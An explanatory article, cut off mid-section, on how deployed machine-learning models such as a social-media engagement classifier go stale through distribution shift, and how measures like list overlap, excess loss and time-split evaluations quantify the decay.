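# Why deployed machine-learning models go stale, and how retraining and refreshed features slow the decay

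## What it means for a deployed model to go stale

Engineers build a machine-learning model by fitting it to past cases with known answers, then run it on new cases. This works as long as the new cases resemble the old ones, but on a social network the resemblance fades quickly. *Fighting Redundancy and Model Decay with Embeddings* (Shiebler, Belli and colleagues, 2018), a paper by engineers at Twitter (now X), describes how a trending topic there might all but disappear within weeks, days or even hours. A model trained on older posts then has to judge posts about topics that were not in its training data.

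Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Time is only one cause. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes an early handwriting-recognition contest in which census workers wrote the training digits and high-school students wrote the official test digits. Systems with under 1% error on the census workers' writing did substantially worse on the students', even though the systems had not aged. Staleness is a narrower term for performance lost because a model or its inputs have aged.

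### The life of an engagement classifier

A classifier might estimate the probability that a user will engage with a post by liking, reposting or replying to it. Its input, x, consists of the words, hashtags and account mentions in the post. The label, y, is 1 if the user engages and 0 if not.

This is a simplified version of a task that large platforms perform. *Privacy-Aware Recommender Systems Challenge on Twitter's Home Timeline* (Belli, Ktena and colleagues, 2020) released about 160 million examples from a single week, with hashtags and text among the inputs, and took the validation and test examples from the following week. X (2026) describes a similar task in its current "For You" feed, where a neural network predicts the probability of fifteen actions, from a like to an abuse report, and a weighted sum of these probabilities determines the order of the posts.

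To build training data for the classifier, the platform logs the features each time it shows a post. Features are the quantities computed from the raw post and given to the model. The label is not yet known, because the user may like the post in three seconds, in three hours, or never. The system therefore waits a fixed time before recording a 0. Engineers call this wait the join window, because at its end the system joins the features to the label to complete a training example.

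The choice of window affects what the model learns. Twitter's *Streaming logging pipeline of home timeline prediction system* describes an older pipeline whose windows followed the clock instead of starting when each post was shown. Posts shown in the last hour of the day had only minutes to collect a like, so most of them were recorded as negative examples. Because the hour of the day was a feature, this labeling made the model's scores drop steeply in that hour, even though users' habits had not changed.

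After the join, Twitter thinned out the examples, split them by type of engagement and trained the models. It then replaced the old model with the new one on the machines that answer requests. Large platforms make this replacement gradually. In the most cautious procedure in Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025), engineers check a new version for tens of minutes, load it on 10% of the serving machines, watch for faults for 15 minutes, and only then load it on the rest. Meanwhile, the classifier in service keeps scoring posts, logging continues, and the cycle starts again.

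A model's training data is therefore already somewhat old when the model enters service. In Twitter's older pipeline, four to six days passed between logging the data and deploying a model trained on it, a delay known as refresh latency. The data then keeps aging until the next model is deployed, which depends on the retraining cadence, the time between scheduled retrainings. With a latency of five days and a weekly cadence, the newest training example is five days old when the model enters service and twelve days old just before the next model replaces it.

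### Three ways the data can change

The data the classifier receives can change in several ways, and the remedy depends on which kind of change it is. P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, P(y) is the overall rate of engagement, and P(y|x) is the rate of engagement among posts with input x. The classifier estimates P(y|x).

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose #election appears in one post in a thousand in an ordinary month and one in twenty during election week, and users engage with 15% of those posts in both periods. The classifier may still perform worse during election week, because it learned the engagement rate from few examples. If it estimates 8% instead of 15%, the error barely affects overall performance when the hashtag is in a thousandth of posts, but affects it much more when the hashtag is in a twentieth. A hashtag coined yesterday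 is the extreme case, because the model has no examples of it.

Label shift, which some authors call prior probability shift, is a change in P(y) while the make-up of each class stays the same: engaged-with posts look as they did before, and so do ignored ones. In symbols, P(x|y) is fixed. Say that #recipe appears in 2% of the posts that users engage with and in 1% of those they ignore. In a normal week users engage with 10% of all posts. Over a long holiday they have more time, and the rate rises to 20%. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of engagement with a #recipe post was

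0.10 × 0.02 / (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 18%

and is now

0.20 × 0.02 / (0.20 × 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.01) ≈ 33%.

So P(y|x) has changed too. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes this possibility in its definition of this shift. The odds of engagement rise by the same factor, 2.25, for every post, whatever its hashtags, so anyone who knows the new overall engagement rate can correct the old model's outputs with Bayes' theorem, without retraining. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes the procedure.

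Concept drift is a change in the relation between input and label, so that the correct answer for the same input changes. In spring, #eagles mostly marks posts about birds of prey, and a group of birdwatchers engages with 20% of them. In autumn the football season begins. The hashtag is as common as before, but it now mostly marks match commentary, and the same people engage with only 5% of the posts. Belli and colleagues list hashtags whose meaning changes over time among the difficulties of Twitter's data. Adjusting for the overall engagement rate does not correct the error. The relation in the spring examples no longer holds, so the classifier has to be retrained on new ones.

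Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift overlap more than their definitions suggest. Label shift also changes P(y|x), so a loose definition of concept drift would include it. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) excludes it by requiring that P(x) stay fixed when the input causes the label, and that P(y) stay fixed when the label causes the input. The survey also limits label shift to problems where the label causes the input, such as diagnosis, where a disease causes the symptoms. In a feed, the post comes before the like, so pure label shift is at best a useful approximation. Covariate shift can also change the overall engagement rate, P(y). If #election posts draw more engagement than the average post, a week full of them raises it. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that the same change can meet the definitions of both covariate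 shift and label shift, and adds a condition to separate them.

Whether a change counts as concept drift also depends on what x contains. If the classifier has only the hashtag, the #eagles case is concept drift. If it also has the words of the post, match commentary and notes on nesting sites are different inputs, and the right answer for each may be the same in autumn as in spring. The change is then largely in how often each kind of post appears. Richer features can turn some concept drift into covariate shift, provided that the training data included enough examples of both kinds of post.

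The kinds of shift tend to occur together on a live platform, and Holzinger and Colletti (2026) say in *Drift Happens* that the same is true of real data in general. An election, for example, brings new hashtags, changes the meaning of old ones and raises overall activity, all in one week. Researchers therefore use the terms loosely. Shiebler and colleagues call the turnover of topics and hashtags covariate shift, and treat changes in the meaning of words as an additional problem.

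### Telling age from difficulty

A falling score is the obvious sign that a model has gone stale, but it is weak evidence on its own because the newer period may be harder to predict.

The usual score for a classifier of this kind is log loss, or cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. Lower is better. Even a perfect model has some loss because users are not fully predictable, and the amount depends on the period. Suppose every post has a 10% chance of engagement in one week and a 30% chance in another, and the model outputs exactly those probabilities. Its loss is 0.325 in the first week and nearly double that, 0.611, in the second, even though it was right both times.

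Some metrics remove part of this effect. Belli and colleagues use relative cross-entropy, the percentage by which a model's loss improves on that of a naive predictor that assigns every post the average engagement rate in the training data. This corrects for much of the difference in base rates, but not for weeks when hashtags and words are less useful than usual for predicting who will engage. The naive predictor also becomes outdated, because its average comes from the training period.

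The difficulty of real data can vary widely from one period to another. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) tested language models on Ukrainian court decisions from different epochs, and one general-purpose model did better on pre-war decisions than on decisions from the epoch it was trained on. Thomas and colleagues ran two fixed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, on test questions sorted by year. Both models scored higher for later years on a test built from news articles, but lower for later years on a test of predicting scientific citations. The models' age is a poor explanation for the decline on the citation test, because the models date from 2026 and the test ends in 2025, so its later papers are closer to the models' own time.

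What is needed is a reference model that faces the same test period without the handicap of age. Let L(s,t) be the loss, on test data from period t, of a model trained on data from period s. Thomas and colleagues define the excess loss as

ΔL(s,t) = L(s,t) − L(t,t).

The second term is the loss of a model trained on the test period itself, measured on examples held out from its training. If period t is hard, both models have higher loss, so the difficulty largely cancels.

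Some invented figures for the engagement classifier show the effect. The old model was trained in January.

| Test month | Loss of the January model | Loss of a model trained on the test month | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| June | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| August | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Between January and June the old model's loss rises by 0.12, but only 0.05 of that is due to the model's age. The other 0.07 is due to June being a harder month, since even a model trained on June data has a loss 0.07 higher in June than the January model had in January. In August the January model's loss is back at 0.40, but only because August was an easy month. A fresh model would have reached 0.33, so the loss due to age has grown to 0.07 even though the old model appears to have recovered.

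The subtraction is fair only if the two models are alike in everything except the period of their data. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate language model on each year of web text, all with the same design, 411 million parameters and about 8.2 billion tokens (word fragments) of training data. They found that excess loss grew with the distance between the years. Holzinger and Colletti instead trained each model on all the data up to its cutoff, as many companies do, and compared the models across test periods. In this setup a later model has also had more data, so its lead over an earlier one is not due to freshness alone.

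Retraining would have recovered less than the full excess loss, because nobody can serve a model trained on June's data at the start of June. If the best available alternative was a model trained in May, and its loss in June was 0.48, then retraining could have recovered 0.04 of the 0.05 excess loss. Both figures can be calculated only once the labels for June are in.

### The predictor and its features age separately

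In practice, the classifier has at least two ages, because its parts can be updated at different times. One part turns raw posts into features, and another, the predictor, turns those features into a probability. Retraining usually refits the predictor on newer examples but leaves the feature definitions unchanged.

Suppose that in January the engineers listed the 5,000 most popular hashtags and gave each its own input to the predictor. All other hashtags, called out-of-vocabulary items, share one input. In June the team retrains the predictor on June's posts. The predictor's age drops to zero, but the list is five months old, and every hashtag coined since January still uses the shared input. The list is a fixed feature, meaning its definition does not change when the predictor is retrained. The baseline model of Belli and colleagues sorts follower counts and other numbers into 50 ranges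 with boundaries computed from the data, and these also age if nobody recomputes them.

Shiebler and colleagues argue that regularly retrained algorithms can keep up with the shift on Twitter, but fixed features that fail to represent new trends go stale and reduce performance. Their solution was to use embeddings, learned lists of numbers that place similar words, users or items close together, and to retrain these on a separate schedule. Meta likewise updates different parts of one model at different rates. In the late stages of ranking, immediate updates to the embeddings of individual items bring substantial gains, whereas the dense parameters, the weights that process every request, can wait tens of minutes without harm.

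The two ages also make excess loss harder to interpret. If the June reference model in the table used January's hashtag list, the stale list affects both losses and its effect cancels out in the subtraction, just as the month's difficulty does. Suppose a new list, made from June's posts, would lower the reference model's loss from 0.47 to 0.44. Measured against that fully fresh system, the January model's excess loss is 0.08. Retraining the predictor removes 0.05 of it, but the other 0.03 remains until someone rebuilds the list. A team whose reference models all use the old list would never find that 0.03.

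## Measuring the overlap between two time windows

The hashtag list the engineers made in January becomes outdated as users take up new hashtags. The simplest way to measure how fast this happens is to make the list again later and count the hashtags that appear in both versions. Shiebler and colleagues did this at Twitter in 2018 for hashtags, account mentions, linked websites and words. They compared the 5,000 most popular items of each kind in the current week with the 5,000 most popular from a week, a month and a year earlier. The overlap was highest for words. It dropped quickly for the other three kinds, and fewer than half of the current top hashtags had been in the top 5,000 a month before.

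From this they conclude that a month-old model has trained on less than half of today's most popular hashtags. The count does not quite show that, because a hashtag that ranked 6,000th last month, and so missed the list, may still have appeared in many training posts. The conclusion does hold for a model that recognizes only the 5,000 hashtags on a month-old list, such as the engagement classifier a month after January.

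### Ways of counting overlap

Let A be the k most popular items of the earlier period and B the k most popular of the later one. The window overlap, or top-k overlap, is the share of items that the two lists have in common:

o = |A ∩ B| / k.

Two lists of 5,000 hashtags that share 2,000 have an overlap of 40%.

Liu, He and Huang (2024), in *Time Matters*, a study of how biomedical language models age, use Jaccard similarity instead. It divides the shared items by all the distinct items on either list. Two lists with overlap o share ok items and contain 2k − ok distinct ones, so

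J = ok / (2k − ok) = o / (2 − o).

The two lists share 2,000 of their 8,000 distinct hashtags, so their Jaccard similarity is 25%. Published overlap figures are comparable only if they use the same formula, since this pair of lists gives 40% under one formula and 25% under another.

When the lists differ in length, the overlap depends on which one is in the denominator. Suppose users posted 10,000 distinct hashtags last month and 8,000 this month, with 4,000 in common. The shared hashtags make up 50% of this month's list but only 40% of last month's. The monthly hashtag figures in *Non-Parametric Temporal Adaptation for Hashtag Prediction* (Mireshghallah, Vogler and colleagues, 2022) differ by direction for the same reason. For a deployed model, the useful quantity is one-way recall, the share of the new list B that was already on the old list A, or |A ∩ B| / |B|, because the model has to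 handle the new posts.

All these measures give a hashtag with a million uses the same weight as one with a thousand. Weighted coverage corrects this by counting uses. If n is the number of times users posted a hashtag in the later period, weighted coverage is the sum of n over the shared hashtags divided by the sum of n over all of B. Suppose the 2,000 shared hashtags account for 70% of the uses. Then 60% of the hashtags are new, but they account for only 30% of the uses.

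*UK Finfluencers* (2025) provides a very small set of real counts, listing the five hashtags that financial influencers used most on TikTok in each month from April to September 2024. The April and September lists share #money and #savemoney, so their overlap is 40% and their Jaccard similarity is 25%, as in the example. Those two hashtags account for 1,095 of the 2,211 uses on the September list, a coverage of about 50%. One of the September newcomers, #investing, was already fifth in May with 358 uses, so it was probably in use in April too, just below the cutoff.

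### What moves the figure

Increasing the length of the list, k, can raise or lower the overlap. In *Dynamics of ranking* (2021), Iñiguez, Pineda and colleagues studied 30 rankings, including those of universities, English words and software repositories. In rankings that new items often entered, only the top was stable, and items changed places more the lower they ranked. The hot search list of Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, shows the same pattern. Most new hashtags there entered at around rank 45 of 48, according to *Competition for popularity and interventions on a Chinese microblogging site* (2022). On lists like these, a larger k includes more of the unstable part and lowers the overlap. It also makes weighted coverage higher than plain overlap, because most of the turnover is among items with few uses.

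On TikTok, by contrast, the longer list changed less. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) grouped the videos recommended to each user into topic clusters. Between two days, on average 70% of a user's top 10 clusters changed, compared with 62% of the top 20. One likely reason is that longer lists overlap more by chance. Two random lists of k items from a pool of N share k/N of their items on average, and with only about 52 clusters recommended per day, a list of 20 is a large part of the pool.

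In one simple model, the share of a list that is replaced does not depend on its length, k. People in the model mostly copy each other's choices at random, and a fraction μ of choices are new. *Turnover Rate of Popularity Charts in Neutral Models* (2011) gives an earlier result that the number of items entering the list plus the number leaving it is 2k√μ per time step. Entries and exits are equal on a list of fixed length, so the share replaced is √μ. If one choice in a hundred is new, a tenth of the list changes at each step. In the rankings of Iñiguez and colleagues and in the TikTok clusters, the share varies with list length, but in opposite directions, so a team cannot convert a turnover figure for the top 50 into one for the top 5,000.

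The overlap depends on both the gap between the windows and the length of each window. A longer gap lowers the overlap, but not proportionally. Suppose a list shares 60% of its hashtags with last week's list and 45% with the list from four weeks ago. The first comparison gives a turnover of 40% a week and the second about 14% a week, because short-lived hashtags drop out quickly and the durable ones remain. *A New Account of Personalization and Effective Communication* criticizes yearly turnover rates for baby names on similar grounds. The count of new names already depends on list length, the gap and errors in the data, and dividing by the number of years makes the problem worse. Iñiguez and colleagues got a steadier rate by fitting a model that separates the replacement of items from their movement up and down the ranking. When they kept fewer snapshots, the raw turnover between snapshots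 rose, but the fitted replacement rate per unit of time stayed about the same.

The length of the window determines what gets onto the list. An hourly list contains whatever is peaking, while a monthly list contains the hashtags with large totals for the month. On TikTok, a user's top five clusters for a single day took up about half of that day's watch time, but the top five for a six-month period took up only 22% of the period's watch time, because different clusters led on different days.

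Some hashtags trend repeatedly. Annamoradnejad and Habibi (2019), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Twitter Trending Topics*, recorded Twitter's worldwide trends every ten minutes throughout 2018. Most topics trended only once, but #FlashbackFriday entered the top 50 144 times and #FelizLunes ("happy Monday") took first place 46 times. A Monday list will therefore look more like last Monday's than like Tuesday's. Comparing whole weeks removes this weekly effect but not the yearly one. For example, #HappyHalloween is absent from a September list but present on one from the previous October.

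Sampling can also create apparent turnover where none occurred. If the hashtag at rank 5,000 has 100 uses in a sample of posts, chance alone shifts its count by about 10 from one sample to another. Hundreds of hashtags may have counts within that range, so two samples from the same week could give somewhat different lists. More data reduces this noise, which makes long comparisons harder to interpret when the amount of data changes. *Neutral evolution and turnover over centuries of English word popularity* (2017) found that yearly turnover among the 1,000 most common words in books halved about every 58 years between 1700 and 2000. But the collection of books grew over the same period, and in the paper's model a growing collection goes with lower turnover.

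A biased sample can distort a measurement more than a small one does. For *Is the Sample Good Enough?* (2013), Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues collected four weeks of tweets about Syria from Twitter's free filtered stream and from its complete paid feed. The free stream delivered 43.5% of the tweets on an average day, and a smaller share when activity spiked. Its ranking of the top hashtags agreed poorly with the complete feed's for short lists, where the two were sometimes negatively correlated, and agreed better for lists of several hundred. Random samples of the same size ranked even the top ten well. *When is it Biased?* (2014) found that Twitter's separate random 1% feed was also reliable for top hashtags. A change in how the data is collected has a similar effect to a biased sample. Thomas and colleagues link the sharpest yearly change in their web text to an expansion of the crawl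 that supplied it.

One can correct for sampling noise by measuring how much two samples from the same period differ. Liu and colleagues split the data from one period into random halves, measured the similarity between the halves, and compared it with the similarity between samples of the same size from different periods. If two halves of one week share 85% of their top hashtags, an overlap of 40% after a month should be compared with 85% rather than 100%.

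### Published rates of turnover

*Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) tracked which accounts social media users reposted between January 2023 and August 2024. On average, 78% of the accounts a user reposted in one month did not recur in the next. This figure and the TikTok one describe individual users' short lists, so they are weak evidence of how fast a whole platform's most popular items change.

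*Half-life of Youtube News Videos* (2025) measured how long each news video took to collect half of its first day's views. The average ranged from 4 to 15 hours depending on the country. This half-life measures how quickly attention fades, but a video can pass it and still remain on a weekly list.

In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019) used about 43 billion tweets to track the 50 most used hashtags hour by hour. A hashtag stayed in this group for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013, but only 11.9 hours by 2016. They found a similar acceleration in Reddit discussions and Google searches, but almost none in Wikipedia traffic or scientific citations.

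Annamoradnejad and Habibi found a much shorter average stay for 2018, 101.9 minutes in the top 50. Counting each return as a new stay explains only a small part of the gap. In their data, 155,899 topics shared 50 places for a year, so even with all its stays added together, a topic averaged at most 2.8 hours. Most of the gap probably comes from differences between the lists. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues ranked hashtags by total use, whereas Twitter's own trends list includes names and phrases and follows the rate at which users mention them. Neither figure applies to a weekly list of 5,000 hashtags, where a few hours of heavy use can be enough for a place.

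Hashtags don't turn over quickly on every platform. On Jodel, an app where people post to others nearby, popular hashtags tended to stay in use for long periods. *Hashtag Usage in a Geographically-Local Microblogging App* (2019) reports that about 80% of hashtags had no more than a quarter of their uses on their busiest day. Among the rankings Iñiguez and colleagues studied, online platforms replaced their items fastest, followed by sports, while languages were the most stable. Because turnover varies this much, a team needs figures from its own platform, calculated with its own k and window.

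### Changes that list overlap misses

List overlap misses changes in meaning, so it counts #eagles as a shared item even after people have started using it for football instead of birds. Shiebler and colleagues looked for such changes by training word embeddings on tweets from different years, and found that some words' nearest neighbors in the embedding space had changed greatly.

Frequencies can also change without any item entering or leaving. Suppose two hashtags each have half of all uses in one month, and in the next month one has 90% and the other 10%. The overlap is 100%. A distance between distributions registers the change. A common one is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of frequencies and M is their average, it is

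JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL(P‖M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of P log(P/M) over all items. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for lists with nothing in common. For the two hashtags it is about 0.15.

Frequency distances still treat two different words as unrelated even if they mean the same thing, a problem that embeddings address. Liu and colleagues turned each text into an embedding, averaged the embeddings for each period and measured the distance between the averages. If users replace one hashtag with another but keep writing the same sort of post, the average hardly moves. However, opposite changes can cancel out in an average. *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (2023) compares whole distributions of embeddings, which avoids this problem. Both methods depend on the model that makes the embeddings, and that model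 can also become outdated.

To detect changes in a word's meaning, Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, used a language model whose embedding of a word depends on the surrounding sentence. They measured how far a word's embeddings in new text lie from its embeddings in the training data. For example, the embeddings of #eagles in match reports would be far from its embeddings in text about nesting sites.

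Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old examples from new ones. If it does no better than guessing, there is no visible shift in the features. In *Adversarial Validation Approach to Concept Drift Problem in User Targeting Automation Systems*, Pan, Pham and colleagues (2020) did this at Uber, where predictions were often in use for weeks before any feedback arrived. They scored the classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random new example above a random old one, so guessing would score 50%. The AUC was 100% for two snapshots of rider data taken within a four-month period.

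The classifier also shows which features best distinguish the new data from the old. When Pan and colleagues removed the strongest of these, leaving 281 of 309 features, the targeting model's average AUC on later data rose by 3.9%. *Failing Loudly* (2018) ranks the individual examples that such a classifier most confidently labels as new, so that engineers can inspect them.

A perfect score is not always cause for alarm, because the classifier may separate two snapshots using a feature that hardly affects the predictions, such as a counter of days since signup, which rises for every user. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) also notes that engineers must retrain the classifier for every new batch of data, and that the method is not designed for label shift.

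None of these measures uses the labels, so none can show that people now respond differently to the same post. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) offers separate tests for changes in P(x), P(y), P(y|x) and P(x|y), designed so that the sizes of these changes can be compared. The tests that involve y need labels from the new period. The usual rule for statistical tests, as described in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), is to report a shift when the p-value falls below 0.05 or 0.02, but on a platform with millions of posts, even a trivial difference will produce a p-value that low.

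### From low overlap to poor performance

Some evidence links low overlap to worse model performance, though low overlap alone does not prove that a model is doing badly. *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* tested a classifier that detects sentences about shopping, and its performance fell in the months when the text had moved furthest from the development data. Liu and colleagues compared four periods in each of three biomedical datasets. On two of them, predicting diagnoses from clinical notes and finding protein names, Jaccard similarity had correlations of 0.68 and 0.77 with the change in the models' F1 score, a measure of accuracy. The best embedding measure correlated more strongly, at 0.86 and 0.97. These correlations are rough because four periods give few pairs to compare.

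On the third dataset, biomedical question answering, the correlation with Jaccard similarity was only 0.36 and not statistically significant. The pandemic partly explains this. Models trained on earlier questions did worse on later ones, which included questions about COVID-19, but models trained on later questions did not do significantly worse on earlier ones. Jaccard similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict a loss in only one direction.

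In a harder test of the inference, Chang and colleagues trained models to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, one for each year from 2001 to 2015, and tested them on later years. Accuracy fell by only 0.20 percentage points on average. They then tried to predict each model's accuracy from how unusual the vocabulary of the later reviews was, but the error was 6% larger than if they had assumed no change. Adding measures of sentence structure and word meaning brought the error to 15% below that baseline. Distances based on the trained model's own embeddings were by far the best at identifying individual reviews that the model would get wrong, but their predictions of overall accuracy had more than twice the baseline error. In the hashtag data from *Time Will Change Things* (Zhang and Li, 2022), vocabulary overlap also shrank over time, while accuracy dropped once and then partly recovered.

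These results fit the objection in *The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing* (2022) that most shift statistics compare features without accounting for the model that uses them. A large change in the features may do no harm, while a barely detectable one may do a lot if the correct answers have changed. A review classifier can handle praise for a new product because the praise still contains words like "excellent", but a model that relies on specific hashtags has fewer familiar cues to use when new hashtags appear.

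For the engagement classifier, the step from overlap to loss can be made explicit. Let u be the share of posts that contain a hashtag missing from the old list. Since loss is an average over posts, the model's excess loss is exactly

ΔL = u × (excess loss on those posts) + (1 − u) × (excess loss on all other posts).

Overlap helps to estimate u and gives no information about the other two quantities. Some invented figures show how much they matter.

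| Situation | Posts with unseen hashtags | Excess loss on those posts | Excess loss on other posts | Total excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many new hashtags, but the words of the post make up for them | 30% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.013 |
| Many new hashtags, and the model depends on them | 30% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.037 |
| Few new hashtags, but old ones have changed meaning | 5% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.043 |

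The classifier loses most in the last case, where the lists overlap most.

A team should therefore record the share of posts with unseen hashtags. It should also use a reference model with a fresh hashtag list to calculate excess loss separately for posts with and without unseen hashtags. For common hashtags that stay on the list, comparing the engagement rate between periods will reveal cases like #eagles. Excess loss and engagement rates require labels, so until those arrive, the team can use overlap and the distance measures to decide where to look first.

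## How performance falls as a model ages

Overlap shows how much the data has changed, but to measure how much performance a model loses, engineers have to test it on labeled examples from later periods. Researchers commonly hold out a random part of the dataset for testing instead. If a new TV series inspired a hundred posts in the dataset, about eighty might go into the training data and twenty into the test. The test therefore contains few of the new subjects that a deployed model constantly encounters.

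In a time split, every training example is older than every test example. *Twitter Topic Classification* (Antypas, Ushio and colleagues, 2022) compared a time split with a random split on 11,267 tweets that people had sorted into 19 topics, such as sports and music. One language model, pretrained on tweets up to the end of 2019, had an average F1 of 59.6 with the random split and 57.2 when trained on the first year of tweets and tested on the second. F1, which runs from 0 to 100 here, combines the share of posts assigned to a topic that belong there with the share of the topic's posts that the model finds. The comparison is not exact, because the random split's test set also included tweets from the first year.

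A cleaner design keeps the test set fixed and changes only the training data. One model is trained on old examples, and another on the same number of examples, some of them from the test period. Any difference between their scores is then due to the training data.

In the fullest version of this test, researchers cut the data into periods, train one model on each, and test every model on every period. The results form a grid, with a row for each training period and a column for each test period. The training and test periods are the same on the diagonal, and the gap between them grows with distance from it. A model's excess loss on a test period is its loss minus the loss of the model trained on that period. If age harms the models, excess loss rises with distance from the diagonal.

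### Language models trained on single years

Thomas and colleagues filled in such a grid for each of three large collections of web text, the longest of which covers 2013 to 2025. In all three, the excess loss of their single-year models was smallest near the diagonal and rose smoothly away from it. The makers of the collections had filtered the web in different ways, so no single filter is likely to explain the result.

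The grid also shows that models trained on recent text do worse on older text. For the same pair of years, however, the excess loss was larger when the older model was tested on the newer text, which is always the direction in deployment. A likely reason is that pages mention past people and events but cannot mention future ones.

The spread of AI-written text could have caused some of this. In the two collections that run past 2022, the estimated share of AI-written text was flat until ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and then rose sharply. But other properties of the text, such as its mix of subjects and the length of documents, had already been shifting for years.

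These models were small and were tested on how well they predicted text. The grid is good evidence that loss grows with the gap, but it does not show how much performance a larger model would lose in a particular application.

### Test results also go out of date

Many teams have one fixed model and dated test questions, but no fresh model for comparison. Such a model's scores can rise or fall on later questions, as those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna did on the citation and news tests. Thomas and colleagues also found that two Gemma 3 models were better at telling true Reddit posts from fake ones when the posts were later, in a set dated 2012 to 2019. All of those posts came years before the models' training data ended, so the models' age can't explain the trend.

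A model's score from one period poorly predicts its score in a distant one. One study tested 19 open-weight models on 12 dated datasets and used each earlier score as a forecast of a later one. The older the score, the larger the error, and the largest errors grew the most. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems sorted by release month, scores run from 0 to 1. The average error in forecasting the next month's score was 0.082 using the latest month's score and 0.187 using a score 12 months old.

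Models may have seen the older programming problems during training, which would inflate their early scores. But in an analysis limited to the months after each model's training data ended, forecasting from the latest month still gave 49% less error than forecasting from the average of all earlier months.

Averaging performance over many years can also lead a team to choose the wrong model. On a test of sorting scientific papers by subject, a team using the long-run average would have chosen Llama-3.1-70B in all 11 years studied, though Qwen3-32B in thinking mode was the best model in 10 of them. The average still included the years before Qwen overtook Llama.

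### Decay on social media

In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on about 90 million tweets up to the end of 2019. They then continued its training with 4.2 million new tweets for each quarter of 2020 and 2021, saving a copy each time. They tested every copy on 300,000 separate tweets from each quarter.

Their score, pseudo-perplexity, comes from hiding each token in turn and having the model guess it from the rest of the tweet. A value of 4.5 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 4.5 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. These are nine of the 64 cells:

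| Last quarter in the training data | Tweets from early 2020 (Q1) | Tweets from late 2020 (Q4) | Tweets from late 2021 (Q4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2020 | 4.521 | 4.692 | 5.140 |
| Q4 2020 | 4.533 | 4.361 | 4.859 |
| Q4 2021 | 4.467 | 4.263 | 4.463 |

The oldest model's score worsens by 13.7% over 21 months (top row). Across all the models, scores typically worsened by almost 10% after one year. In the last column, the oldest model scores 15% worse than the one trained on data up to the end of 2021. Scores for up-to-date models (the diagonal) hardly change, so tweets from late 2021 were not much harder for a model with current training data.

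The newer models had also learned from more tweets, which could explain some of their lead. To test this, Loureiro and colleagues trained an extra model on twice as many tweets from the third quarter of 2021 and none from the fourth. On fourth-quarter tweets it scored 4.534, compared with 4.565 for the regular third-quarter model and 4.463 for the fourth-quarter model. About 30% of that quarter's improvement therefore came from more data and 70% from newer data. The newer data helped with recent references, such as the series *Squid Game*, which had just come out. Only the model trained through the end of 2021 ranked "Squid" first for the gap in "Looking forward to watching ___ Game tonight!"

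Predicting hidden words more accurately does not guarantee better classification. Zhang and Li tested classification directly on four Twitter datasets. They trained classifiers on the earliest part of each dataset and split the rest chronologically into four equal-sized slices. The table gives the accuracy of a classifier built on BERTweet, a language model pretrained on tweets.

| Task and period of the whole dataset | Training period | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 |
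|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance on COVID-19 policies, February–August 2020 | 90.2% | 82.8% | 84.0% | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| Fake news, 2006–2018 | 62.9% | 61.5% | 65.6% | 62.2% | 63.6% |
| Hate speech, October 2018–October 2019 | 67.9% | 78.3% | 76.8% | 64.8% | 61.2% |
| Hashtag prediction, September–December 2011 | 77.1% | 60.2% | 61.2% | 64.8% | 64.9% |

Stance detection performance fell by almost 12 points within half a year. The conversation had moved from masks and the virus to Donald Trump. Opinions on some subjects also changed, which is known as concept drift. Of the tweets that mentioned Anthony Fauci, then a leading US health official, 54% supported him in the first slice and 89% in the second.

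Zhang and Li conclude from these results that time harms performance on all four tasks. The table supports this less well for fake-news and hate-speech detection. Fake-news detection shows no trend over 12 years, and with fewer than 900 tweets per slice, chance could produce most of the differences. An older type of neural network did lose about six points on that task. Hate-speech detection improved by ten points before it declined. Aging does not improve a model, so the first slice was probably easier than the training period, and the later slices may have been harder. Distinguishing harder data from aging would require a fresh model for each slice.

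Pramanick, Beck and colleagues (2022) made such a comparison over much shorter periods in *The challenges of temporal alignment on Twitter during crises*. They divided the tweets about each disaster into an earlier and a later half. They trained one classifier only on the earlier half and another on the same number of tweets, drawn equally from both halves. They then tested both classifiers on the same tweets from the later half.

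For Hurricane Sandy in 2012, with about 22,000 tweets over 17 days, a classifier trained without later tweets had an F1 of 81.2, compared with 87.7 for one trained with them. In two collections covering 26 and 19 disasters, the average differences were 4.4 and 4.1 points. Those two collections were collected by keyword search, which may have hidden some of the change in vocabulary, whereas the Sandy data included affected users' tweets regardless of wording. All three differences overstate what retraining could recover during a disaster, because the better classifier was trained on labeled tweets from the same days as the test tweets.

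### Why some tasks lose more than others

Ushio and Camacho-Collados made a similar comparison on five Twitter tasks in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024). They trained ten language models on older labeled tweets, then repeated the training with a set of the same size that included tweets from the test period. The last column below is derived from the sizes of their datasets.

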